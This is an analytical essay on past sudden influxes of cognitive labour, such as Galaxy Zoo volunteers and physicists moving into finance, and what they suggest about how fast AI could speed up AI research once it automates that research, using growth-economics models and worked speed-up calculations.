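# Historical cases of a sudden influx of cognitive labour into a field, and how much they sped up progress

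## The question and what a clean test would need

An influx of cognitive labour is a large increase, within months or a few years, in the thinking work that goes into a field of research or analysis. It can come from emigrating scholars, online volunteers, or professionals who switch subjects because the new one pays better or has become urgent. Economists of research have long asked how much an influx speeds up progress, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a new use for the answer. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, cognitive labour in AI research may increase many times over, while the computing power for experiments ("compute") increases much less. Nobody has yet seen this happen on such a scale, and past influxes in other fields are the nearest thing to a precedent.

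In a talk at the AI company Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said he thought AI would probably make cognitive labour abundant, but he was much less sure how that would affect the pace of progress. He published the transcript in June 2024 as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. He supported the first claim with a rough calculation. The chips that train a model can afterwards run copies of it, and in his toy example they manage 40 million forward passes (single runs through the network) every second. Even if a model needed a thousand passes to match one second of a good researcher's thought, the chips would do the work of 40,000 researchers working around the clock. AI companies at the time had only hundreds of people advancing their best systems.

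He compared two views. The first is simply that putting more into research gets more out. On this view, even ten times the labour would speed up AI progress a good deal, and Davidson thought there was a real possibility that fully automated research would make software progress ten times faster. (Software progress is every improvement that does not come from using more compute.) The efficiency of training algorithms had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At ten times that pace, it would improve by four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, in one year.

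Davidson had heard the second view from many economists. It holds that some input other than labour becomes a bottleneck, such as experiments that need scarce compute, or people who insist on approving certain decisions themselves. In its extreme version, no amount of cognitive labour can make progress more than two or three times as fast as before. Davidson did not choose between the views. He said that one of several inputs was about to increase enormously, and that the result was hard to predict with any confidence without earlier examples. As he first worded it, there had been no cases of a huge amount of cognitive labour entering a scientific field where anyone could observe the acceleration.

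A reader who signed as Morgan_Rivers disagreed in a comment of 30 June 2024, and offered three examples with speed-up estimates produced by Claude 3.5, Anthropic's language model. For Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers classified galaxies, Claude put the speed-up at 10 to 20 times for the classifying itself and perhaps 2 to 3 times for the study of galaxy shapes as a whole. For the physicists and mathematicians who moved into finance, it gave 5 to 10 times in areas such as options pricing and 3 to 5 times overall. For the growth of university computer science departments in the 1960s and 1970s, the figures were 5 to 8 times in theory and algorithms and 3 to 4 times for the whole field. The commenter added a fourth comparison that pointed the other way. Open-source and academic work on language models has thousands of times more contributors than the leading companies and seems to make less headway,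 presumably for want of compute. (The two groups differ in pay, organisation and access to one another's results as well, so compute is only one candidate.)

Davidson replied in September 2024. He found the first two cases useful as reference points but had doubts about the third. He wrote that all of them lacked a measure of the change in overall pace "that isn't completely made up", a fair criticism, since Claude had given its figures without data or a method. He also noted that none of the influxes came near the scale of what AI would bring, but added that if mild influxes could bring threefold speed-ups, a tenfold one became more plausible. He thought the question could be studied empirically by listing the achievements of each period and asking experts what they make of them. He also reworded his original remark to say that there had not been *many* examples in which labour rose hugely,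 other inputs remained constant, and somebody accurately measured how much the field accelerated.

### Four tests

The reworded remark is most of a research design. It lacks one condition, a standard of comparison, and with that added a clean historical case has to pass four tests:

1. Labour rose by a known factor.
2. The other inputs (data, instruments, compute, money, posts) stayed fixed.
3. Somebody measured the pace of progress, on the same scale before and after.
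4. There is a counterfactual, that is, some way to tell how fast the field would have moved without the influx.

Measuring the first, the increase in labour, takes more than a head count, because people differ in hours and skill. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. They divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, in which a less able recruit, who is paid less, counts for less. In the 2017 working paper, this number rises 18-fold for semiconductors between 1971 and 2014. The rise is 8-fold if they count only the share of each firm's research that its patents tie to semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broad count. Even with good records of a single industry, their highest industry-wide figure is about three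 times their lowest. (For Intel alone, which was tiny in 1971, the factor is 347.) A count of arrivals also overstates the rise in labour if newcomers take posts that others would have held, because part of their work then replaces the output of people already in the field (displacement).

Davidson's doubts about the computer science departments concerned the second test. Compute grew along with the departments in those decades, so one cannot tell which of the two caused the progress. Some of the results, such as proofs about algorithms, also needed nothing except thought, and a field with no other input passes the test trivially without showing anything about bottlenecks. He thought finance was a better case because the data stayed roughly constant while the effort rose, but he suspected that the field had an unusual surplus of data, and a surplus would not limit progress even if it stayed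 constant. In Galaxy Zoo, the volunteers worked through what he called a "data overhang", a backlog of images that professionals had no time to look at. For a comparison with AI research, the other inputs should therefore be scarce as well as fixed.

The size of a speed-up can depend on what is measured and on what scale. Claude's two figures for Galaxy Zoo, 10 to 20 times for one task and 2 to 3 for the field, describe the same event. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises the measure by a constant percentage. A *Should-Read* note from Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, agreed that ideas are getting harder to find on such a scale but questioned why it should be the benchmark. Suppose a field has 100 results and adds 5 a year, and an influx raises that to 15 a year and keeps it there. Counted in results per year, the speed-up is permanently threefold.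 Counted as percentage growth, it starts at threefold (15 per cent against 5), but after twenty years the field has 400 results where it would have had 200, and the speed-up is only 1.5 (3.75 per cent against 2.5). Both counts are correct, but percentage growth is a natural measure for chips, where users care about ratios, while it is hard to say what it would mean for theorems.

The fourth test, ruling out reverse causality, is the most demanding. Anyone who compares a field before and after an influx is assuming that the new people caused the progress, when the progress may have attracted the people. A discovery can make results easier to get, and people then join the field because results are coming quickly. Suppose a new instrument would by itself triple a field's pace, and five times as many people come to use it. A historian who counts people and results will record a threefold speed-up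 from five times the labour, even though the newcomers may have contributed nothing.

It is also possible to underestimate the effect of added labour. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the semiconductor industry kept enlarging its research because demand for better chips grew so fast that the gains were worth the falling returns. Since chip density kept doubling every two years while labour rose, a naive observer would conclude that the extra researchers achieved nothing. The best protection against error in either direction is to study an influx caused by something outside the field, such as a state collapsing or a government driving out its scholars, because the researchers then arrive whether or not the subject is ripe for progress. Even this protection is incomplete, since an outside event large enough to move thousands of researchers, such as an epidemic, tends to move money and data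 too.

### The research equation

To say what would have happened without the newcomers, one needs some account of how labour turns into results. The standard one in growth economics is short:

pace = constant × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the amount of research labour, A is the stock of results so far (such as transistors on a chip or bushels of maize per acre), and the pace is how much A grows in a year. The two exponents describe different problems.

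The exponent λ (lambda) determines duplication loss, the output a field loses because people working at the same time repeat or obstruct one another's work. If λ is 1, there is no such loss, and twice the researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.75, doubling the staff multiplies the pace by 1.7, and ten times the staff multiplies it by 5.6. If λ is 0.5, ten times the staff multiplies it by only 3.2. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", and it occurs when firms race for the same patent or teams pursue the same obvious next step. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 for their main results, repeat the work at 0.75, and acknowledge that there is no consensus on the right value. One economist they cite has considered values above 1, since researchers can also help one another. They add that λ probably differs between the short and long run, because a field that tries to double its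 research within a year will face duplication and a shortage of talent that gradual growth would soften. A sudden influx should therefore show a lower λ than the slow expansions from which economists usually draw their evidence.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how earlier results affect later ones. If φ is positive, each result makes the next easier to get; if it is negative, each makes the next harder, an effect called fishing out; if it is zero, earlier results have no effect. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate and leaves A^(φ−1) on the right, so a research staff of constant size can sustain a constant percentage growth rate only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is below 1, even if it is positive, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that each further percentage point takes more labour than the last.

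Many early models of growth through research set φ at 1, which implies that more researchers mean permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, because research had expanded enormously and growth had not sped up to match. In his modified model, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows rather than on the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues later studied individual products. Their best-known finding is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, according to the 2017 version of their paper, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

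The chip figures show how much the fourth test, the counterfactual, can change the answer. Density grew by about 35 per cent a year throughout, so a before-and-after comparison finds no speed-up from 18 times the labour. But without the extra researchers the pace would have fallen. The 2017 estimates put 1 − φ at about 0.2 for chips. With λ at 1, the equation then implies that if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, growth would have slowed to roughly 9 per cent a year by 2014. (It would not have slowed 18-fold, to 2 per cent, because a slower industry would have used up fewer of the easy ideas.) By that comparison, the added labour made the 2014 pace four times what it would have been. That figure comes from a model, which is weaker evidence than a second semiconductor industry with no influx would be.

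### Why the labour factor matters

Most accounts of an influx, including Claude's, report a speed-up without giving the factor by which labour increased. For example, Galaxy Zoo had over 250,000 volunteers, finance gained "several thousand PhDs", and the departments "grew rapidly", but none of these descriptions compares the new labour with what was there before. Without that comparison, we can't use the case to estimate the effect of an influx of another size.

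The labour elasticity does carry over, at least roughly. It is the logarithm of the speed-up factor divided by the logarithm of the factor by which labour rose. If it is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace, and if it is 0, adding labour makes no difference. In the research equation, it equals λ when the influx arrives, before the stock of results has had time to change.

A threefold speed-up implies an elasticity of log 3 / log 5, or 0.68, if it came from five times the labour, and log 3 / log 20, or 0.37, if it came from twenty times. With a hundred times the labour, the first elasticity predicts about 23 times the old pace (100^0.68) and the second about 5 times. Reaching Davidson's tenfold pace would take about 29 times the labour in the first case and more than 500 times in the second. He is therefore right that threefold speed-ups from mild influxes would make a tenfold one more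 plausible, but how much more depends on how mild the influxes were. The speed-up of 3 to 5 times that Claude gave for finance would be strong evidence for Davidson's view if the number of people doing that kind of work had doubled, but would support the economists if it had risen fiftyfold.

### When one input stays fixed

The research equation has a gap that a defender of bottlenecks will notice at once. It contains labour and past results and nothing else, so that with enough labour the pace can rise without limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), a paper listed among Jones's research papers, state the contrary thought: growth may be limited less by what people do well than by what is essential and yet hard to improve. To put that into figures one needs a second input. The usual tool is the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution",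 which economists devised for factories that combine workers and machines:

pace = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is again labour and K is the other input, for instance compute. The weight α sets how much each matters at the start, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes a product of powers (the Cobb–Douglas function), in which each extra worker helps less than the last but the pace has no upper bound. When ρ is below 0, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other, so if K is fixed, there is a maximum pace that no amount of labour can exceed.

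Davidson worked with this formula in an essay of 2025, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using equal weights (α = 0.5) and a compute supply fixed at K = 1. With ρ = −0.2 the arithmetic goes as follows. Ten times the labour gives 10^−0.2 = 0.63; the average of that and 1 is 0.815; raised to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, this comes to about 2.8. So ten times the labour brings 2.8 times the pace. A thousand times the labour brings about 10 times. As labour grows without limit its term shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5^−5 = 32, and that is the ceiling. The same steps with other values of ρ give this picture:

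| Labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.00 |
| no limit | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The top rows are bad news for anyone who hopes to settle the matter from history. When labour doubles, the four columns lie within 6 per cent of one another, closer than any measure of scientific progress could resolve. At ten times the labour, a field with no ceiling and a field that can never go beyond six times its old pace differ by about a quarter. Only at a hundred times or more do they come clearly apart. Davidson makes a similar complaint about the published estimates of ρ: they often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the function across several orders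 of magnitude. (Which value suits AI research is a separate dispute, and an open one.)

A constant elasticity is therefore a generous assumption. With ρ at −0.2, the elasticity averages 0.44 over the first tenfold rise in labour and 0.34 over a thousandfold rise. A forecaster who measured the first figure and assumed it stayed constant would expect a thousand times the labour to give 21 times the pace, but the formula gives 10. For the same reason, the predictions of 23 and 5 in the earlier example are too high if something other than labour was in short supply.

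The effect of an influx also depends on how much labour the field already had relative to its other inputs. A reader of the 2025 essay objected that equal weights at today's mix of inputs are an arbitrary starting point. Applied to a world with today's compute and a single, slow-thinking AI researcher, the reader argued, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could advance only about four times faster than that researcher, which is absurd because existing companies already do far better. The objection is sound as far as it goes, and the formula can show how much the starting point matters. With ρ at −0.2, a tenfold influx multiplies the pace by 2.8 in a field whose labour balances its other inputs, by 3.6 in one that starts with a tenth of that labour, and by 2.2 in one that starts with ten times as much. We should therefore expect large speed-ups in fields that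 were short of people and had unread data, even if severe bottlenecks appear later.

The other complication is the length of the period studied. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be nearer to 0, and Davidson's essay takes an explanation from work by Jones in 2003. If a factory doubles its workforce, the workers get in each other's way at first, but the managers later rearrange the floor and find methods that suit the new proportions. If research behaves likewise, a study of the first two years after an influx will show a tighter bottleneck than a study of the first twenty. But the other inputs rarely stay fixed for twenty years, so a study long enough for the field to adapt will rarely pass the second test.

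### A jump in results or a lasting rise in pace

An influx of labour can advance a field a long way without making it any faster afterwards. The simplest example is a backlog. If volunteers finish in one year what would have taken the professionals ten, the field moves ten times as fast that year, then slows to the rate at which new material arrives. Davidson thought AI systems might work through existing records of machine-learning experiments in this way, and quickly "eat up" the insights already implicit in them.

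The research equation gives a similar result even without a backlog. Suppose a field's labour rises tenfold and stays there, with φ below 1. Percentage growth jumps at first, then slows as the easy ideas are used up, and in the long run returns to what it would have been anyway. The level of results stays higher, by a factor of 10^(λ/(1−φ)). With λ at 1 and the values that Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2017, that factor is about 2 for an economy (where 1 − φ is 3.4) and 100,000 for chips (where it is 0.2). The gain for chips equals some 33 years of progress at the field's usual rate, so one-off jumps can differ greatly in size.

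The temporary phase can also be long. Jones argued in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because education, the use of talent and the share of effort going into research were all rising, and none of them can rise for ever. In an earlier paper, he and John Fernald attributed up to three quarters of the preceding half-century's growth to such transitions. Someone who studied only a single decade of that period would have mistaken the temporary pace for a permanent one.

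A speed-up factor therefore needs to specify the period it describes. The chip industry's fourfold speed-up is for 2014, after 43 years of gradual hiring. It implies an elasticity of 0.48, even though the calculation assumed a λ of 1, because easier ideas were used up along the way. Had the same 18-fold increase arrived all at once, the equation would have given an 18-fold speed-up in the first weeks and less in every year after. The early period may matter most for forecasting AI. Davidson said in his talk that steep diminishing returns could bring the pace of software progress back to normal, but he still found a temporary tenfold speed-up alarming because the systems making those gains would already match the best human researchers at the start.

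## Volunteers classifying galaxies: Galaxy Zoo, from 2007

On 11 July 2007, astronomers at Oxford and several other universities opened a website called Galaxy Zoo and asked the public to sort pictures of galaxies by shape. The pictures came from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which covers about a quarter of the sky. Most large galaxies are either spirals, which are flat discs with arms, or ellipticals, which are smooth and rounded.

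Astronomers want to know a galaxy's shape because colour alone can mislead them. *A Zoo of Galaxies* (Masters, 2013) explains that a galaxy's colour depends mainly on its stars and turns red some time after new ones stop forming, while its shape reflects how the stars move. Spirals are usually blue and ellipticals usually red, so many researchers used colour as a stand-in for shape and missed the exceptions. For example, *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) reports that 18 per cent of ellipticals in a sample chosen by eye showed signs of star formation, compared with 5 per cent in a sample that another team had chosen without looking at the shapes.

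Computers could not yet classify galaxies well enough, so people had to do it by eye. Astronomers had trained neural networks on small sets of expert classifications, but they had also fed in quantities such as colour, and *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014) reports that these dominated the result. Kevin Schawinski, then a doctoral student at Oxford, classified 50,000 galaxies in seven 12-hour days, which was about 5 per cent of the survey, according to *Galaxy Zoo* in *Bit by Bit*.

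Schawinski classified about 595 galaxies an hour, or one every six seconds. At that pace, the 893,212 images would have taken him 1,500 hours, or 38 weeks of ordinary office hours. Fortson, Masters and colleagues (2011) therefore exaggerated when they wrote in *Galaxy Zoo* that all the world's astronomers together could not have inspected the whole sample. But nobody wanted to spend most of a year on it, and one person's opinion of each galaxy would not have shown how often that person was wrong.

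### From votes to a catalogue

Volunteers read a short tutorial and had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly. They then saw one image at a time and chose among six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (for instance, one seen edge-on), merger, and "star or don't know". The founders had hoped for 5,000 classifications a day, enough to classify every galaxy five times in about three years. They got about 8 million in the first ten days, 160 times the rate they had hoped for. By the time of the first paper, in March 2008, about 100,000 people had made more than 40 million classifications, a mean of 38 per galaxy.

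Lintott and colleagues first removed 36 suspicious accounts and any repeat votes by the same person, together about 4 per cent of the data. They then calculated the share of each galaxy's votes in each category. A galaxy entered the "clean" sample if at least 80 per cent of votes agreed on its type, and the "superclean" sample if at least 95 per cent did. A galaxy with 38 votes, for example, needed at least 31 for "elliptical" to enter the clean sample as an elliptical. The team also tried giving more weight to volunteers who tended to side with the majority, but this changed little.

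The choice of threshold matters more. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010), in *Galaxy Zoo 1*, estimated its cost after correcting for the tendency of distant spirals to look like ellipticals:

| Agreement required | Galaxies left unclassified | Galaxies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 19% |
| 60% | 33% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 3% |
| 95% | 88% | none |

Volunteers looked at nearly 900,000 galaxies, the number they are usually said to have classified, but agreed firmly on the shape of somewhat over 300,000. Where they agreed, they were about as good as professionals. Of the ellipticals in Schawinski's sample that reached the clean sample, volunteers also classified more than 99.9 per cent as elliptical. The team also compared the direction of spiral arms with a catalogue by another astronomer, Longo, and found ten disagreements, all of which proved on inspection to be Longo's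 errors.

### The speed-up for the task

In the 38 weeks or so between the launch and the first paper, one professional working 40 hours a week at Schawinski's pace would have looked at about 900,000 galaxies. The volunteers cast 40 million votes:

40,000,000 / (595 × 40 × 38) ≈ 44

By this count, the volunteers did the task 44 times faster than one professional could have. In the first ten days, they were about 235 times faster. Both figures are a little low, since Schawinski called his week "really hard work" and could hardly have kept up that pace for most of a year.

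They also assume that a volunteer's vote is worth as much as a professional's look. If it took three votes to match one look, the factor over the whole period would fall from 44 to 15. If one professional look were as good as all of a galaxy's votes together, the professional would have finished at about the same time as the volunteers, and there would be no speed-up. Claude's estimate of 10 to 20 times, from the comment that proposed this case, therefore implies that two to four votes equal one professional look. That is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

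The second phase, Galaxy Zoo 2, offers a rough check. Volunteers answered more detailed questions about the brighter galaxies, such as whether a spiral had a central bar. The University of Alabama's *Citizens Help Astronomers Classify 300,000 Galaxies, UA Researcher Co-Authors Description* estimated that the work would have taken one full-time researcher about 30 years. The site ran for 14 months, so the volunteers were about 26 times faster. Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, counted over 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies. Thirty years of full-time work would allow about 14 seconds for each classification, which is reasonable for a longer questionnaire. Fortson and colleagues give over 60 million for the same phase, probably because they counted every answer separately. The speed-up figure again treats volunteers' and professionals' judgements as equal.

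Much of this labour was repetition, which would normally count as duplication loss, but the team wanted it because the spread of votes shows how certain a classification is. Still, each extra vote adds less than the one before. When 80 per cent of people would call a galaxy elliptical, ten votes measure that share to within about 13 percentage points. Halving that error to about 6 points takes 38 votes, nearly four times the labour.

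### What happened to the study of galaxy shapes

The catalogue let astronomers separate shape from colour in a very large sample for the first time. About 80 per cent of galaxies followed the expected pattern of blue spirals and red ellipticals, but the rest included many red spirals and blue ellipticals. The red spirals were the more important find. Something had stopped them forming stars without disturbing their shape, and they became part of the evidence that slow, gentle processes matter in the development of most galaxies. Many astronomers had previously emphasised violent mergers. According to Masters (2019), in *Twelve Years of Galaxy Zoo*, more than half of the most massive spirals are red.

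Galaxy Zoo also tested Longo's claim, based on 2,817 spirals, that galaxies prefer to rotate in one direction. Its sample was about ten times as large, and at first the volunteers' votes also favoured one direction, anticlockwise. But they still favoured anticlockwise when the team showed them mirror images of the same galaxies, so the bias came from the volunteers, or perhaps from the layout of the buttons. After correcting for it, the team found no evidence that galaxies prefer either direction.

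Other discoveries came from volunteers who asked about what they saw. A Dutch schoolteacher called Hanny was the first to ask about a glowing cloud beside a spiral galaxy, though other volunteers had seen it before her. Astronomers named it Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object") and interpreted it as a light echo, gas still lit by radiation from the surroundings of a black hole that has since become inactive. On the project's forum, volunteers collected small, round, green galaxies they called "peas". They noticed that the peas all shone unusually brightly in one spectral line of oxygen, taught one another to recognise them, and found more than 250. Carie Cardamone, a graduate student at Yale, then worked with them on a full analysis, which showed that the peas were dwarf galaxies forming stars at an extreme rate.

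The team's own papers did not increase in proportion to the labour. Fortson and colleagues list two papers from the first phase in 2008, six in 2009 and eight in 2010. By 2019 the team had published over 60 across all phases, or about five a year over twelve years, although the votes had flooded in at the start. Masters also found over 1,000 papers that used or mentioned the classifications, about 83 a year. She searched for the phrase "Galaxy Zoo", so her count includes passing mentions, and she did not compare it with the output of the whole field. Even if all of those papers added to the field's output, they would have tripled it only if the field would otherwise have published about 42 a year. Some surely displaced other papers that the same astronomers would have written.

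Claude's other figure, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times for the field, therefore cannot be checked directly, but one can ask what would have to be true for it to hold. Suppose classifying takes up a share *s* of a field's working time and becomes *k* times faster, while the rest of the work goes on as before. The whole field then speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With Claude's own range of 10 to 20 for *k*, a speed-up of 2 to 3 would require astronomers who studied galaxy shapes to have spent between half and three quarters of their time sorting pictures. They spent less than that. Schawinski's marathon took one week and led to several papers.

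The hundred thousand volunteers put in only as much working time as 44 people would in about nine months. If, say, 200 researchers were studying galaxy shapes at the time, the volunteers increased the field's labour by 22 per cent. For that increase to double the field's pace, the labour elasticity would have to be about 3.5, far above 1.

Amdahl's law can understate the effect of an influx because it starts from how people spent their time beforehand, and nobody spends time on a project that is out of reach. Before Galaxy Zoo, nobody was classifying 900,000 galaxies, so work that depended on such a catalogue did not exist. Labour aimed at the one step that blocks everything else can speed up research by far more than its share of hours suggests. This applies to questions about rare kinds of galaxy, which need a large sample before anyone can study them. For many other questions, a larger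 sample mainly gives a more precise answer, and precision grows slowly. Ten times as many spirals make the random error in a test like Longo's about three times smaller. The estimated speed-up of 2 to 3 may well be right for the narrow study of how shape relates to colour and surroundings in nearby galaxies, but it looks too high for the study of galaxy shapes as a whole.

### After the backlog

The project's history supports Davidson's view that the volunteers were clearing a backlog. According to the University of Oxford's *Science for everyone*, they had met the team's enlarged target of more than 30 votes for every galaxy by November 2007, four months after the launch. After that, more votes on the same simple question could add little.

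The volunteers were still available, so the team looked for more work for them. In Galaxy Zoo 2, they answered harder questions about roughly a quarter of the same galaxies. They then classified images from the Hubble Space Telescope, in sets of about 120,000 and 48,000 galaxies. All of these sets were smaller than the first, which had nearly a million galaxies, and the supply of labour no longer limited how many galaxies the project could classify in a year.

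The images themselves were part of the new limit. If a spiral is too faint or distant for its arms to show, volunteers will classify it as an elliptical, however many of them look at it. Lintott and colleagues stress that this bias comes from the survey data and would affect any classifier. They could correct for it statistically, but only for galaxies whose distance they could work out from a spectrum. Spectra were available for 76 per cent of the objects at first and 88 per cent after the survey's next data release. Unusual objects also needed telescope time. In an early Physics World article, *eyeballing the universe*, the founders said they already had telescopes, including Hubble, lined up for follow-up studies.

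Trained researchers were also scarce. They were needed to remove the biases, compare the votes with other catalogues and write the papers, which volunteers mostly did not do. The full catalogue from the first phase came out in July 2010, more than two and a half years after the project met its voting target. Classification of the Hubble images was under way by then, and the team published the results in 2017. In 2019 the classifications from two further surveys were still unpublished. Galaxy Zoo had greatly increased the supply of quick visual judgements, but the supply of people who could turn those judgements into findings grew much less. It is therefore misleading to treat these two kinds of labour as a single quantity L in the research equation.

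### Networks trained on the votes

The volunteers' work also removed an obstacle to automation, the shortage of classified galaxies for training neural networks. In 1995, a team preparing to train such networks had six experts classify about 830 galaxies. Galaxy Zoo supplied hundreds of thousands of examples, and by 2010 members of its team had used them to train a network to reproduce the volunteers' judgements.

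By 2019 the volunteers needed help from machines, because new surveys were about to deliver more galaxies than the public could handle. According to Masters, the main site had begun to train a neural network on the volunteers' votes at the end of each week. The network could soon classify the simplest galaxies well, and it selected the more complex ones for people to look at. One vote could now help to classify many galaxies that the volunteer never saw, so the number of volunteers no longer measures the labour that went into the catalogue. Only the first years of Galaxy Zoo come close to testing the effect of added human labour with the other inputs fixed, because afterwards both the images and the machines were changing.

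## Physicists and mathematicians in finance, from the 1980s

In the 1980s and 1990s, banks and investment funds hired people with doctorates in physics and mathematics as "quants" (quantitative analysts). Unlike the Galaxy Zoo volunteers, who supplied quick judgements and left the research to astronomers, the quants did the research themselves. They worked out what complicated contracts were worth, estimated how much a firm could lose, and searched old prices for patterns that might predict new ones. In the exchange that proposed this case, Claude estimated that quantitative finance moved three to five times faster as a result.

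### Why they came

Part of the attraction was a piece of mathematics. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy (or sell) something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a fixed date. Traders had no agreed way to work out what such a right was worth until 1973, when Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published one. Their argument starts with someone who has sold an option to buy a share. If the share rises a little, the seller loses some fraction of that rise on the option, and she can cancel the loss by owning the same fraction of a share. The fraction changes as the price moves, so she keeps adjusting her holding. Her combined position then carries no risk and must earn the same interest as a safe loan, since otherwise somebody could make money for nothing. Only one option price meets that condition at every moment:

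C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the fixed price in the contract, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. N(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. This version assumes that the share pays no dividends and that the owner can use the option only on the final day. A trader can look up everything except σ, the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns. If S and K are both 100, T is one year and r is zero, the option is worth about 8 at 20 per cent volatility and about 12 at 30 per cent.

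The formula solves a differential equation that a change of variables turns into the equation for the spread of heat, which every physicist has studied. A physicist could therefore be useful to a bank before learning much about banking. The formula also had a market in which it could be used, because the Chicago Board Options Exchange began listing options in the year it was published.

Banks could not use physicists and mathematicians freely until the law changed. Rules from the 1930s capped the interest banks could pay and separated ordinary banking from securities trading. The United States removed the caps between 1980 and 1984, weakened the separation from 1987 and repealed it in 1999. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares education and pay in finance with the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. Finance employed unusually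 educated people before the 1930s, lost that lead under the 1930s rules, and regained it after 1980. Five-year changes in an index of deregulation account on their own for about 40 per cent of the changes in finance workers' relative education over the next five years.

Computers explain the rise in finance's relative pay and education less well than deregulation does. Information technology began to take up a larger share of the industry's capital in the 1960s, but relative pay and education did not start rising until 1980, and finance had been just as skilled in the 1920s. *Skill Biased Financial Development*, an earlier paper from the same project, attributed more of the change to technology and new financial products. The later emphasis on deregulation is persuasive about timing, but the century contains only one long fall and one long rise, which is little more than two observations.

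Pay in finance then rose enough to draw people out of other careers. Philippon and Reshef found that finance workers earned about the same as similarly educated workers elsewhere until 1990, but 50 per cent more by 2006. Greater risk could explain about half of the increase.

Scientists also had reasons to leave universities. American physics departments had grown quickly after the Second World War and stopped growing around 1970, which left them training more physicists than they could employ. In October 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator in Texas where about 2,000 people worked. The decision had nothing to do with finance, which would help to separate cause from effect. But it came more than ten years after finance had begun to hire more skilled people, and without a count of the physicists who went on to banks, researchers cannot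 use it to estimate what they achieved there.

At least some of the progress in finance attracted the newcomers, rather than resulting from their arrival. Philippon and Reshef observe that many financial innovations came before the rise in skills. They cite a review by Silber that lists 38 new products and practices between 1970 and 1982, when the influx had barely started.

### How many came

Claude's "several thousand PhDs" arrived over about twenty years, but the best long record of skills in finance doesn't show how many people were already doing this work. In that record, Philippon and Reshef count anyone with more than a high-school education as skilled, so a bank clerk with a year of college counts as much as a former particle physicist. By their figures, the ratio of high-skill to low-skill hours grew about 1.8 times as much in finance as in the rest of the private sector between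 1980 and 2005. If the number of quants had grown by only that factor, a threefold speed-up would require a labour elasticity of 1.9, which is implausibly high. The number of quants surely grew much more, but the education figures don't show how much.

Two of their other measures come closer. They used expert ratings from 1977 to score occupations by the mathematical aptitude required. Finance's score rose slowly relative to the rest of the economy after 1950 and faster after 1990, which fits the arrival of the quants fairly well. They also found, in a household survey, that about three quarters of the rise in finance's relative pay between 1980 and 2005 came from a shift towards better-paid occupations. Finance was therefore changing whom it employed as well as paying the same people more. But the aptitude scores are assigned to occupations, so a physicist who becomes an analyst raises finance's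 score no more than any other new analyst does.

The influx can also be estimated from spending. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, use figures from French (2008) to calculate that spending on price discovery, the effort to work out what securities are worth, has risen from 0.3 to 1 per cent of American output since 1980. Dividing this spending by skilled pay, as Bloom and colleagues do for research, gives an effective number of people. If skilled pay kept pace with output per worker, that number grew as fast as the spending share multiplied by total employment. Employment rose by about half between 1980 and the mid-2000s, so the labour factor is about 3.3 × 1.5, or 5. This figure is rough because the spending includes fund managers' profits and covers traditional stock-pickers as well as quants. The number of quants alone could have grown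 much more than fivefold from a small base.

### Did the other inputs stay fixed?

The data grew in most of the field, contrary to Davidson's supposition that it stayed constant. In the 1960s, the University of Chicago's Center for Research in Security Prices put the monthly prices of New York Stock Exchange shares since 1926 on computer tape, which gave researchers twelve prices a year for each share. By 1993, they could get a record of every trade and quote on the main American exchanges. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) used data recorded to the millisecond, and a six-and-a-half-hour trading day contains 23 million milliseconds.

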